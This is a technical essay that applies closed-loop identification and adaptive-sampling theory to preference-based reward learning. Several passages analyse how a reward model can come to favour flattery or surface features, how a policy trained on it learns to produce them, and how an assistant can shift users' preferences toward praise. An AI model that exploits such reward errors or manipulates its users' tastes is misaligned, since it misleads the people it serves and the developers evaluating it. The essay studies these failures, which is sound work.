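Glushchenko and Lastochkin require the first sum to grow without limit while Σζw stays bounded, so that the error shrinks to zero. With random disturbances, it is enough for Σζw to grow more slowly than the first sum. Past outputs cannot serve as their own instruments because they contain past disturbances. Glushchenko and Lastochkin replace them with simulated outputs, made by passing the input through an auxiliary model. Under feedback, the input also contains disturbances, so such a simulation has to start from r.

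Many instruments are valid, but they differ in precision. Gilson and Van den Hof (2005), in *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification*, list the analyst's choices: the number and type of instruments, a filter to apply to the data beforehand, and a way of weighing the equations if there are more instruments than coefficients. The example above shows how much these choices matter:

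- With r(t−1) as the instrument and no filter, the variance of the estimate is 1/N.
- *Prefiltering* here means subtracting half of the previous value from every value of u and y. This removes the persistence, leaving only the fresh shock as the error, and the variance falls to 0.75/N.
- The filtered input also carries traces of earlier values of r. If the analyst simulates the whole part of the filtered input that comes from r, and uses that as the instrument, the variance falls to 0.32/N.

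The last version needs about a third as much data as the simplest one. But to build it, the analyst must already know how the disturbance persists and how the loop responds to r, which is much of what the experiment was meant to find out. Gilson and Van den Hof note that the minimum-variance estimator requires exact knowledge of the noise model, and they propose bootstrap methods that approximate the missing information from the measured data.

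A poor approximation does less harm here than a wrong noise model does in the direct method. Any fixed linear filter of r is still unrelated to the disturbance, so a wrong filter or a crude simulation makes the estimate less precise but leaves it consistent, as long as the instrument is still correlated with the input.

*Optimal instrumental variable method for closed-loop identification* (2011) develops separate approaches for known and unknown controllers. If the controller is known, the analyst can recover r even if nobody recorded it, in this example by adding y(t) to u(t). The analyst can also simulate the entire loop to build a better instrument. If the controller is unknown, the analyst needs a record of r and has to estimate how the input responds to it. One way is the two-stage method that Gevers and colleagues describe. The analyst first fits a model of the input given r and uses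 it to simulate the part of the input that r caused. The analyst then fits a model of the output given this simulated input to estimate the effect.

### A guarantee for one finite record

The results so far describe the estimate as the number of observations grows without limit. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) bounds the error after a finite number of observations from a single run. It uses an injected signal as the instrument and requires no knowledge of the controller.

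They estimate the system's response to one unit of input at each time lag. In an unstable system this response grows with the lag, so a model that stops at any finite lag would leave out the largest effects. They avoid this by describing the unstable part backwards in time. For example, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) is the same as x(t) = 0.5x(t+1) − 0.5u(t), and the effects shrink in that direction. The model therefore includes some later inputs as well as earlier ones.

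The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The system is linear and does not change, and none of its natural modes sits exactly on the border between growth and decay.
- The controller keeps the system's average squared state bounded. It may be nonlinear, but it can use only past outputs.
- The injected signal is Gaussian, fresh at each step, recorded, and independent of the noise.
- Sample averages that involve the feedback settle close to their expected values. Standard results cover this for stable linear loops with Gaussian signals, but for nonlinear controllers it is an extra assumption.

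Under these conditions, and once the record is long enough, the error is with high probability at most a constant divided by √(λN), apart from logarithmic factors and the error from cutting off the response at a finite lag. Quadrupling the data therefore roughly halves the error. Here λ measures the strength of the instrument. When the controller uses only past outputs, λ is always positive because the current injected signal reaches the input in full, but λ can be very small.

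A simulation shows how the controller affects λ. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran one unstable system under eight controllers, with 80 trials each and records of 50 to 6,400 observations. The error fell at the predicted rate under all eight, but a controller that barely stabilized the system needed far more data than a standard optimal one to reach the same accuracy. Under the barely stabilizing controller, each injected push kept affecting the loop for a long time, which made it hard to separate the effects of different lags. So both sluggish and tight control can weaken an instrument. Tight control weakens it in the smallest loop because the controller cancels most of r immediately, which a controller that sees only past outputs cannot do.

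### Experiments that need feedback

If the experimenter can choose between open and closed loop, the better choice depends on what is limited. For the same input variance, open-loop data give more precise estimates of the system, according to Gevers and colleagues. Plants often have a limit on the output instead, for reasons of safety or product quality. For that case, the earlier comparison by Gustavsson and colleagues favoured feedback. It concerned the system

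y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t) + c·e(t−1),

with a cap on the output's variance. They measure the information in an experiment by the determinant of the information matrix, which combines the precision of all the coefficients. The best input is

u(t) = ((a − c)/b)·y(t) + white noise.

The feedback term is the minimum-variance controller, and the noise raises the variance to the cap. In the degenerate case, a = c, the formula gives no feedback, so an open-loop input does equally well.

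The 1976 example, with a = −0.8, b = 1 and c = 0, shows the size of the gain. Let the fresh shocks have variance 1 and the cap be 3. With no input at all, the output's variance is already 2.78, which leaves 0.22 for the experiment. The feedback u = −0.8y cuts it to 1 and leaves 2. The table gives the resulting variances, each multiplied by N:

| Experiment with output variance 3 | Effect of the input (b) | Carry-over (−a) | Ideal feedback gain (a/b) |
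|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, independent random input | 12.5 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| Open loop, input that flips sign every step | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Feedback u = −0.8y plus random noise | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Switching between u = 0.016y and u = −1.616y | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Feedback makes the estimate of b three times as precise as the better open-loop input does, but it makes the carry-over harder to estimate. Switching between two controllers, with each used half the time, gives the same information as adding noise.

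For the system with c = 0, Gustavsson and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop experiments reached the same optimum when they capped the variance of the input instead. When the output's variance is capped, their rule of thumb is to use whatever is known about the system to reduce that variance by feedback, then add a random signal until it reaches the limit. However, finding the best controller requires already knowing the system.

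They also report two experiments on a fully loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean, one lasting 78 minutes in open loop and the other 59 minutes with a simple controller and an added rudder signal. Compared with the first experiment, the rudder commands in the second had about four times the variance, but the ship's heading had only a quarter. The two experiments produced similar models that were about equally accurate. An open-loop experiment was impossible for another of their systems, a ball rolling along a tilting bar, because the ball would quickly have rolled off.

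### Data for designing a controller

The last column of the table concerns the feedback gain that would keep the output steadiest, which an engineer would calculate from the estimates of a and b. Under feedback, the errors in those estimates partly cancel, so the calculated gain is more precise than either estimate.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, generalize this result. They judge an experiment by the controller it leads to, using the average squared difference between the system's output under that controller and under the ideal one. If the model class contains the true system, the record is long, and the controller depends smoothly on the models of both the system and the noise, the best experiment runs in closed loop. For minimum-variance control, and for designs that make the loop imitate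 a chosen model, the best controller to use during the experiment is the ideal controller itself.

Since nobody knows the ideal controller beforehand, they propose collecting some data in open loop, using it to design a controller, and collecting the rest with that controller running. They prove that this beats a purely open-loop experiment if there is enough data in total and a large enough share of it comes from the second part.

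In simulations with 1,000 observations, the loss of performance after open-loop experiments was 14 times as large as after experiments under the ideal controller, and 74 times as large with a weaker random signal. These ratios overstate the advantage of the closed-loop experiments, because their inputs had about 9 and 54 times the variance of the open-loop ones. With equal input variance, the improvement was still more than 50%. The two-part scheme did almost as well as the ideal experiment for most ways of dividing the data. But when the open-loop part was too short, the first model was sometimes so poor that the controller based on it made the system unstable, and Hjalmarsson and colleagues left those runs out of their averages.

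The advantage disappears if the controller depends only on the input's effect and not on the noise model. In that case, Gevers and colleagues conclude that open-loop data are best.

### The cost of excitation

Every added signal disturbs the system that the controller is trying to keep steady. In the smallest loop, r adds β²σr²/(1 + βk)² to the variance of the output. Multiplying this by the variance of the instrumental-variable estimate gives

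β²σv² / N,

in which neither the strength of the signal nor the strength of the controller appears. For a given precision, the extra output variance summed over the whole experiment is therefore fixed.

With β = 2 and σv² = 1, a standard error of 0.1 requires a total of 400 in added output variance, summed over the observations. The strong signal (σr² = 1) adds 0.44 to the variance for 900 observations, and the weak one (σr² = 0.01) adds 0.0044 for 90,000. Without r, the output's variance is 0.11, so the strong signal makes it five times as large, while the weak one raises it by only 4%. The weak signal suits a plant that can tolerate small deviations but not large ones. However, the experiment takes a hundred times as long, and the system must not change in the meantime.

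## Which control results hold for preference comparisons

The proofs so far concern machines. To apply them to human judgements, put the judge in the place of the machine and the policy in the place of the controller:

| Control engineering | Thermostat example | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| System | Room | Judge |
| Input | Heating | Pair of answers shown |
| Output | Indoor temperature | Label: which answer the judge picks |
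| Disturbance | Weather | Unrecorded state of the judge, such as expertise or tiredness |
| Controller | Thermostat | Policy, including its retraining on earlier labels |
| Added signal | Coin toss that sets the furnace | Random sampling of answers |

Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood in the usual way is an instance of the direct method, because the fit ignores how the policy chose the pairs. The method requires a delay, which comparisons normally provide because the policy writes both answers before the judge picks one. But the pairs may vary too little, the noise model may be wrong, and the judge may change during the experiment.

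Kobalczyk and van der Schaar arrive at similar requirements from causal inference. They treat the texts that a judge sees as a treatment and the label as its outcome. The data then identify the effect of the texts under these assumptions:

- The recorded label is the one that the judge would give to this pair however it came to be shown. (Causal researchers call this "consistency", which has nothing to do with consistent estimators.)
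- No unrecorded factor affects both the texts and the label.
- Every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing.
- A limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the label.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

The features are needed because no dataset could contain every possible pair of texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that ordinary data collection meets such assumptions, though they are sufficient rather than necessary. For example, if a judge's score is a weighted sum of features, the comparisons must vary in every direction of the feature space but need not include every combination of feature values.

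### Selection on recorded labels

Suppose that the score is such a weighted sum. Let x be the difference between the features of the two answers and θ the weights, so that the judge picks the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀx)). The policy chooses the pair for comparison i using only the earlier record and its own random draws. Write π for the probability of that choice. The log-probability of the whole record is then

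Σ log π(xᵢ | earlier record) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where yᵢ is the label. The policy does respond to what people want, but only through earlier labels, which the developer has. Given those labels, the first sum is the same number for every candidate θ. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the same weights as it would if someone had fixed the pairs in advance.

For example, a judge compares answers A and B, then compares the winner with C. If A beats B and then C, the probability of the record is P(A beats B) × 1 × P(A beats C). The 1 is the probability that the policy picks A versus C after A wins, since the rule requires that comparison. A developer who had planned both comparisons beforehand would maximize the same expression. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) uses this step for adaptive experiments in generalized linear models,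 a class that includes the logistic model here.

The estimate also has to approach the true weights as comparisons accumulate. For any pair, the true weights give the label a higher expected log-probability than any other weights that imply a different choice probability. This holds whatever rule selected the pair, just as the proof for the prediction-error method held whatever rule chose the input. The selection rule still has to include enough pairs for which the true weights and other weights imply different choice probabilities.

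The *information matrix* measures this. Each comparison adds p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to it, where p is the probability that the judge picks the first answer. The matrix grows in every direction if its smallest eigenvalue rises without limit. According to *Strong Consistency of Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Hu and Ying, 1999), this growth is enough for consistency when the pairs are fixed in advance and the features are bounded. When the pairs depend on earlier labels, the paper's theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue to grow faster than the logarithm of the largest. The paper cites a counterexample by Lai and Wei which shows that, in linear regression, growth in every direction is not enough by itself.

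The extra requirement is mild. Suppose a policy shows nearly identical pairs, apart from occasional random ones. If comparison i is random with probability 1/√i, a million comparisons will include about 2,000 random pairs, far more than the logarithm of a million, which is about 14. If the probability is 1/i, there will be only about 14 random pairs, and their number will grow no faster than the logarithm, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

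Successful learning pushes towards the bad end of this range. Chen, Hu and Ying note that most optimal control rules make the smallest eigenvalue vanish relative to the largest, because they keep returning to similar inputs. The same happens in a toxicity test that converges on the dose that kills half the animals, although the estimate is still consistent if the dose changes in steps small enough that it settles slowly. A policy that converges on one style of answer would produce similar data.

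Maximum likelihood can be consistent even if a poor model is used to select the data. *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response* (Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe, 2019) studies a procedure that always picks the input expected to be most informative, given a current estimate. It proves that maximum likelihood on the resulting data is consistent regardless of which estimator supplies that estimate. However, the procedure is designed to pick informative inputs, and training a policy to score well does not reward it for doing so.

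Selecting which comparisons to use can even help a reward model learn. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small reward model on 100 comparisons of a simulated running robot, with labels computed from a known reward. The model predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 samples chosen at random raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue under the current model raised it to 96%. This is one small experiment without human judges, and the paper's theorem does not cover adaptive selection because it assumes independently drawn pairs.

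Selection on the current label can bias the fitted score gap even with unlimited data. Suppose that judges prefer A to B by a true score gap of 1, and that the developer discards half of the labels favouring B as probable mistakes. This doubles the odds in favour of A, so the fitted gap tends to 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. Selection on earlier labels causes no such error in the limit, although it can still bias estimates from a finite record.

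### Bundled features

Now let answers differ in quality and in an unwanted trait, such as flattery. Judges give quality a weight of 2 and the trait a weight of −0.5, so they mildly dislike it. But whenever the policy writes a better answer, it also adds the same amount of the trait. The score difference for every pair is then

2 × (difference) − 0.5 × (difference) = 1.5 × (difference).

The comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on quality and the trait. Weights of 0.5 and 1 fit exactly as well as any others with the same sum, however many labels the developer collects. Each compared pair adds the same amount to all four entries of the information matrix, so the matrix has no information about raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount.

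Developers often add a penalty on large weights to make the fit stable. Among all pairs of weights that sum to 1.5, a penalty on their squares selects the smallest, 0.75 and 0.75. (With a finite record it also shrinks the sum a little.) The resulting reward model pays for a trait that people dislike, and pays as much for it as for quality:

| Weights (quality, trait) | Chance of picking the answer with one more unit of both | One more unit of the trait only | One more unit of quality only |
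|---|---|---|---|
| True: (2, −0.5) | 82% | 38% | 88% |
| Rival: (0.5, 1) | 82% | 73% | 62% |
| Penalized fit: (0.75, 0.75) | 82% | 68% | 68% |

Only the first column of percentages appears in the data. As in the 1976 example, the rival models make different predictions only once the controller changes. Here, that happens when the developer trains the policy on the reward model. If the trait is easier to produce than quality, the policy will learn to produce it.

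Testing on held-out comparisons won't reveal a reward model's errors if those comparisons contain the same bundle as the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which used three simulated robot tasks and 52,326 comparisons labelled from a known reward. The reward models predicted between 93% and 98% of test preferences correctly, but policies trained on them succeeded at reaching a target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for policies trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60% compared with 99% for feeding a patient, and 1% compared with 97% for scratching an itch.

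In the feeding task, this happened because nearly all the recorded motions approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth rose and fell with the actual distance. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues had made the motions by adding noise to an expert policy, so earlier feedback had not created the bundle, but a bundle does the same damage whatever its origin. The features were also not perfectly bundled, since removing the irrelevant ones slightly improved test accuracy.

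Caution during policy training does not necessarily help. Chen, Chen and colleagues construct an example in which the two options in a recorded pair never differ in one feature, so any weight on that feature fits the data. The best option has this feature, but a "pessimistic" learner, which judges each policy by the worst score consistent with the data, never chooses that option.

New comparisons can separate bundled features. If the policy trained on weights of 0.75 and 0.75 starts to add flattery without improving its answers, and judges compare those answers with plain ones, they will pick the flattering one 38% of the time. This implies a weight of −0.5 for flattery, and since the two weights sum to 1.5, the weight for quality is 2. A developer who stops after one round knows only the sum and can't work out the individual weights. Using two policies that mix the features differently solves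 this problem in the same way that using two controllers did in the 1976 example.

With near-bundling, the weights are still identifiable, but estimating them takes many comparisons. Estimating the trait's weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 430 comparisons in which only the trait differs. If these make up 1% of the data, the developer needs about 43,000 comparisons in total.

Screen layout can also be part of a bundle. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for judges who systematically favor the answer on the left. Suppose that the true gap between a new and an old model is 1 and that the left position adds 0.4. If the new model's answer is always on the left, the fitted gap is 1.4. The easiest form of excitation is to decide the order by coin toss. The gap is then 1.4 when the new model is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right. The average of the two is the true gap of 1,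 and half their difference is the position effect of 0.4.

### A confounder

When an unrecorded state of the judge affects both the answers and the label, more variation in the answers reduces the error but need not remove it. The algebra is easiest if the label is a number, such as a strength of preference:

label = θz + s

z = κs + w

Here z measures how much more technical one answer is than the other, and θ is the effect of that difference on the label. The judge's expertise is s, and it raises the label directly. The policy picks up signs of expertise and responds with strength κ. The rest of the variation, w, comes from random sampling and is independent of s. Least squares then tends to

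θ + κσs² / (κ²σs² + σw²).

If θ, κ and both variances equal 1, the estimate is 1.5, so the reward model overestimates the value of technical language by 50%. If the variance from sampling is only 0.01, the estimate rises to 1.99.

The formula resembles the one for the smallest control loop but has the opposite sign, because the assistant goes along with the disturbance instead of working against it. An assistant that tries to please gives experts what they already like, which makes technical language look more popular than it is. The structure also differs, because s reaches z directly rather than through an earlier output. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* covers this case and shows that the direct method loses consistency when the disturbances acting on the different signals are correlated.

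A delay between writing and judging does not prevent confounding by expertise, because an expert is still an expert when judging. Preventing it depends on whether the developer has recorded everything from which the policy could detect expertise. If the policy saw only the prompt, its choice of answer is random among people who typed the same prompt, so a reward model fitted separately to each prompt would have no confounding. In practice, a reward model generalizes across prompts, and it may score technical language too highly because the people who ask technical questions like it. The problem is worse if the assistant also uses a memory of past conversations that the reward model is not given. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers need to adjust for such characteristics of users, and in 2025 they knew of no earlier work on preference learning for AI that had addressed this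 kind of confounding.

An instrument removes the bias even without a record of expertise. In the equations above, the covariance of w with the label is θσw² and its covariance with z is σw². Their ratio is θ (1 in the example) for any κ. The variance of the estimate is about σs² / (Nσw²) for N comparisons, so the instrument is weak when sampling varies little.

The developer must know w to use it. One source is a logged random assignment, such as which version of the model answers. The developer can also compute w from the policy by sampling many answers in the same context, averaging how technical they are, and subtracting that average from the technical level of the answer shown. The remainder is due to sampling alone. This method requires an exact copy of the policy as it was when it produced that answer, and of all the input it had received.

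*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes instrumental variables as the remedy when reward models reward surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. That goes too far if the problem is bundling, because an instrument must affect the label only through the feature under study, and random sampling changes many features at once. Suppose that each unit of w also raises quality by 0.5, and that quality has a weight of 2. The instrumental estimate of θ is then 2 instead of 1, which is worse than the 1.5 that least squares gave without this complication. To separate length from quality, the developer needs something that changes length alone, or at least one instrument for each feature. Even then, no instrument will stop a reward model from rewarding a feature that judges really do prefer.

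### Preferences that the AI has changed

Control engineers usually assume that the machine does not change during the experiment, but a judge may change because of the experiment. Suppose that people start with a weight of θ on praise, and that long exposure to an assistant's policy adds α to it. If every judge has had that exposure, their labels follow the weight θ + α. With θ = −0.5 and α = 1, this weight is 0.5, and judges pick the answer with more praise 62% of the time, compared with 38% before exposure.

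Labels collected under that policy cannot separate the two numbers, because a lasting taste of 0.5 with no influence would produce the same data. Randomly sampling the answers in each comparison fixes the other cases but not this one, because it varies only what people judge, not what they have already experienced. Each label now also depends on earlier answers, which violates the causal assumption that it depends only on the pair shown.

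The developer could separate them by varying the exposure. If it randomly assigns some people to an assistant that does not flatter, their labels give −0.5, the others' labels give 0.5, and the difference is α. Comparing heavy users with light users would not work, because people who like praise may use the assistant more, which would confound the comparison. Taking both measurements from one person is also harder than taking them from a machine, because nobody can reset a person to the state before exposure.

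If people's preferences change during data collection, the fitted weight mixes the old preferences with the new ones. With 30% of the labels from before the change and 70% from after, the fitted weight is about 0.2, which matches nobody's preferences at any time. This is a disadvantage of using a weak added signal, because it requires a longer experiment, which gives the assistant more time to alter the preferences it is measuring.

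Even after a well-designed experiment has established both θ and α, the developer still has to decide whether to train the assistant on −0.5 or on 0.5. An engineer whose machine has worn in would use its current behaviour without hesitation, because the machine has no view about which setting is right. People do have such views, and they may regard a change in themselves as learning or as damage. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have learned to spot fluent errors, in which case the later preference is better informed. Someone else may have become dependent on praise and wish that they had not. Both changes can have the same α, so the developer cannot tell them apart from the labels. Theorems about changeable people can establish what follows from each choice of standard, but choosing the standard is not a statistical question.

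### Where the analogy breaks down

The linear formulas are only approximate for choices between two answers, because the logistic function is curved. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2, and the judge's unrecorded mood raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability, independently of what the policy shows. In a linear model the mood would average out and leave an estimate of 2. In the logistic model the judge picks the better answer 98% of the time in one mood and 50% in the other, or 74% overall, which gives a fitted gap of 1.05. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45, so the fitted gaps preserve the order of the answers but distort their spacing. Noise failed to average out in nonlinear control loops for the same reason. An instrument also no longer gives the exact weight, but a valid one can still show whether the weight is positive, negative or zero, since random variation in a feature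 shifts the labels only if the feature matters to judges.

Preference data also come from many judges, while an engineer usually studies one machine. Selection on recorded labels is harmless only if the reward model describes each label correctly given the pair, and a model of the average judge may not. In the earlier example, half the users are experts, who have an 80% chance of preferring a technical answer, compared with 30% for everyone else. Suppose each user compares a technical answer with a plain one, and only those who pick the technical answer go on to a second such comparison. Of these users, 73% are experts, and the technical answer now wins 66% of the time. The technical answer's fitted score advantage is therefore 0.68 in the second round, compared with 0.20 for all users.

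The policy used only a recorded label here. The error arises because a person's taste persists from one comparison to the next, like the persistent disturbance that biased the direct method, and the fix is also to model the persistence. If the developer records who gave each label and fits all of a person's labels together, with that person's taste as an unknown, the policy's terms again drop out of the likelihood.

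The indirect method has no close counterpart, because no short equation describes how a language model responds to feedback, and retraining changes that response from round to round. The condition that compares the controller's memory with the system's does not carry over either, because it relies on linear dynamics, which a series of separate judgements does not have. Unlike an engineer studying a plant with a human operator, a developer can save the policy, run it again on the same prompts and compute the probability of each answer, though outside researchers usually cannot.

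Finally, a thermometer has a fixed scale, while comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. This protects the estimate from some disturbances. A judge whose bad mood lowers every score by the same amount still gives the same labels. But it also makes some kinds of influence undetectable. If months of use raise or lower a person's satisfaction with everything the assistant writes by the same amount, the comparisons do not change.

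## Proofs and tests for learners that choose their own comparisons

When a policy chooses comparisons using only recorded labels, maximum-likelihood estimates still approach the true scores as long as informative comparisons keep arriving. But real datasets are finite, and a policy that favours whatever has won so far may stop collecting the comparisons that would correct its mistakes.

### An unlucky start

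Suppose that a developer tests two styles of answer, A and B, against the same standard answer. Each style really wins half of its comparisons. The developer tries each style once, then gives the third comparison to the style with the better record, or to A if they are level. Four starts are equally likely. The table gives each style's average win rate after the third comparison, taking the mean over its two possible results:

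| First results | Third comparison goes to | A's average | B's average | Higher of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A wins, B loses | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A loses, B wins | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both lose | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four starts | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Both styles come out at 0.44, although the true rate is 0.5, because an unlucky start is less likely to be corrected than a lucky one. If A wins its first comparison, it always gets a second, which tends to pull its average down towards 0.5. If A loses while B wins, A gets no second comparison and its average stays at zero.

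No labels are missing or false. Over 1,000 repetitions of this experiment, A would be in about 1,750 comparisons and win about 875, or half. The bias arises because a repetition in which A lost once and then dropped out counts as much as one in which A had two comparisons. A developer who runs the experiment only once cannot tell which kind of record it produced.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, derive the bias in this example for any pair of win rates. If A wins at rate a and B at rate b, A's average falls short by a(1 − a)b/2 in expectation. They also prove a general theorem for any number of options. After a fixed number of rounds, the expected average of every option is at or below its true value if the selection rule meets two conditions:

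- If the rule picks an option, it would also have picked that option with a higher average from the same number of samples, all else being equal.
- If the rule passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks.

The bias is zero only if the number of times the rule samples an option does not depend on that option's own results. With two options, the first condition alone is enough. Several standard rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average; ε-greedy, which does the same except for a small share of random picks; and upper-confidence rules such as lil' UCB, which favour options with few samples.

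The theorem concerns each option's expected average, so some averages may still be too high in any one run. Nie and colleagues simulated five options with true means of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.38 and 0.25 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They ran each rule 10,000 times for 100 rounds. At least three of the five averages were too low in 66% of the greedy runs, 59% of the ε-greedy runs and 74% of the lil' UCB runs. With sample sizes fixed in advance, the figure would be 50%. In shorter experiments on the same options, the bias after 40 rounds was between −0.27 and −0.37, larger in magnitude than the true gap of 0.25 between the best two options.

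### Correcting the averages

One remedy is to draw two samples whenever the rule picks an option, using one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. The estimate from the second set is unbiased but uses only half the data. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 40 rounds or fewer, this method's mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the plain averages. Weighting each observation by one over its probability of selection gave two to four times the error of the plain averages.

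Their own correction calculates how probable the results are given the sequence of choices that the rule made, because a rule may abandon an option after one bad result but would seldom do so after a good one. It divides the ordinary likelihood by the probability that options with the assumed means would have led to that sequence of choices. Estimates for options that the rule abandoned early then tend to rise.

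The greedy rule makes this calculation difficult because a tiny change in an average can switch its choice. Nie and colleagues therefore add random noise to the averages before the rule compares them. Greedy selection then picks option k with probability proportional to exp(average of k / τ), where τ sets the amount of noise.

In the short experiments, between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained, and the mean squared error fell to between 40% and 99% of its original level. After 1,000 greedy rounds, the error fell to about 1% of its original level or less. Some of that last gain must come from the noise, because with two options whose means are 1 and 0.75 and τ = 1, the noisy rule picks the better one only about 56% of the time and so keeps sampling both. This excitation would have improved even the plain averages. The method requires the exact selection rule and has to be in place before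 collection starts, so it can't repair an existing dataset.

### Stopping early and reporting the winner

The theorem applies when the option and the number of rounds are both fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider it misleading for practitioners, who often stop when the results look good and then report the option that did best. They prove that favouring successful options during sampling pushes sample averages down, but that stopping on good results or choosing the apparent winner pushes them up.

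In the first table, for example, each style has an expected average of 0.44, but whichever style looks better at the end has an expected average of 0.69. On average, the same experiment therefore underestimates each style but overestimates the winner.

Letting results determine when to stop has a similar effect, even without adaptive sampling. Suppose that a developer alternates between two models and stops as soon as the first model wins a comparison. If that model's true win rate is p, its observed win rate at that point has an expected value of p·log(1/p)/(1 − p). A model with a true win rate of 30% would have an expected observed rate of about 52%.

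For an option named in advance, Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers both sampling and stopping:

bias = −(covariance of the option's average with its number of samples) / (expected number of samples).

If an option gets more samples when it does well, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. In the first table, the covariance for A is 0.109 and its expected number of comparisons is 1.75, which gives a bias of −0.06. If a good result ends the experiment, high averages come with small samples and both signs reverse.

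When all three effects occur together, whether the net bias is positive or negative depends on the procedure. Shin and colleagues prove that lil' UCB, when run until its stopping rule applies, always overestimates the option it reports. In their simulations with three options, the overestimate was larger when the options were further apart, because the procedure then stopped after fewer samples.

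A developer who retrains until the new model beats the old one, then reports the winning margin, should therefore expect the margin to shrink in use. Collecting a fixed number of fresh comparisons after choosing the model would give an unbiased estimate of the margin. This kind of bias also fades if every option keeps receiving samples, but it lasts when the policy drops an option for good.

### Wrong estimates that the data never contradict

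Suppose style A wins 70% of its comparisons, style B wins 50%, and the developer always uses the style with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A loses its first comparison and B wins its first. A's average is then zero and B's will always be above zero, so the developer uses B, the worse style, forever. The estimate for B becomes very accurate, but the estimate for A stays at zero because the developer never tries A again.

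The same can happen when the choice is a number. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) gives an example in which the output is θ times the input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5. At each step, the decision maker estimates θ by least squares and sets the next input to the estimate minus 1. A decision maker who knew θ would set the input to 1.5.

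If the estimate reaches 1, the input is zero. The output is then pure noise whatever θ is, so the estimate stays at 1. Estimates near 1 lead to small inputs, which reveal little about θ, so the estimate improves slowly. Keskin and Zeevi simulated 2,000 runs of 10,000 steps, and 20% of them settled at 1 and were still there after 30,000 steps.

The estimate provably reaches the true value if the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit, and settles at 1 if that sum stays finite. For any true value other than 1, the estimate has a positive probability of settling at 1.

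Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied systems that move at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the action taken and on an unknown parameter. The controller always acts as if its maximum likelihood estimate of that parameter were correct. They showed that the estimate settles on a value that correctly predicts the system's movements under the actions then in use, but may predict wrongly under actions the controller no longer takes.

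*Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) describes a similar failure that Lai and Robbins (1982) found in repeated least squares. A decision maker tries to steer an output to a target using inputs, without knowing the intercept or slope of the output's response. For some parameter values, the inputs converge with positive probability to the wrong level.

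Den Boer and Zwart extend the proof to a seller who repeatedly estimates demand and charges the price that looks best. In their proof, early random errors drive the price to the highest level allowed and keep it there. They concede this may be very unlikely, and that a real manager would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest the price can also settle inside the permitted range, and that it almost never settles on the best price.

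For example, suppose that average demand is really 10 − p at price p. The seller could settle on any row of this table:

| Seller's estimate of demand | Price that looks best | Predicted demand | Actual average demand | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − p (correct) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 16 − 4p | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 − (2/3)p | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

In the second row, the seller greatly overestimates how strongly buyers react to price, so it charges 2 and loses 36% of the possible revenue. Sales average 8 units, exactly as predicted. As in the 1976 control example, many models fit the data when the system is operated in only one way. But here each estimate also determines the price, and its prediction happens to be right at that price.

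### How much variation restores learning

Den Boer and Zwart repair the seller's method by setting a minimum for the spread of past prices. After t periods, the variance of all prices charged so far must be at least

c·t^(α−1),

where c is a positive constant and α lies between 1/2 and 1. The seller charges the price that looks best unless this would break the rule. In that case, the seller picks the best-looking price outside a band around the past average. The estimates then converge to the true values, with a mean squared error of order log(t)/t^α.

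The required variation can therefore shrink over time, whereas persistent excitation requires a lasting minimum. With c = 1 and α = 0.6, the standard deviation of past prices must be at least 0.40 after 100 periods, 0.16 after 10,000 and 0.06 after a million. A larger α makes the estimates converge faster but keeps the seller away from the best price for longer. Over T periods, the lost revenue is at most of order T^α + T^(1−α)·log T. The best choice of α is therefore just above 1/2, which gives a loss only slightly above order √T.

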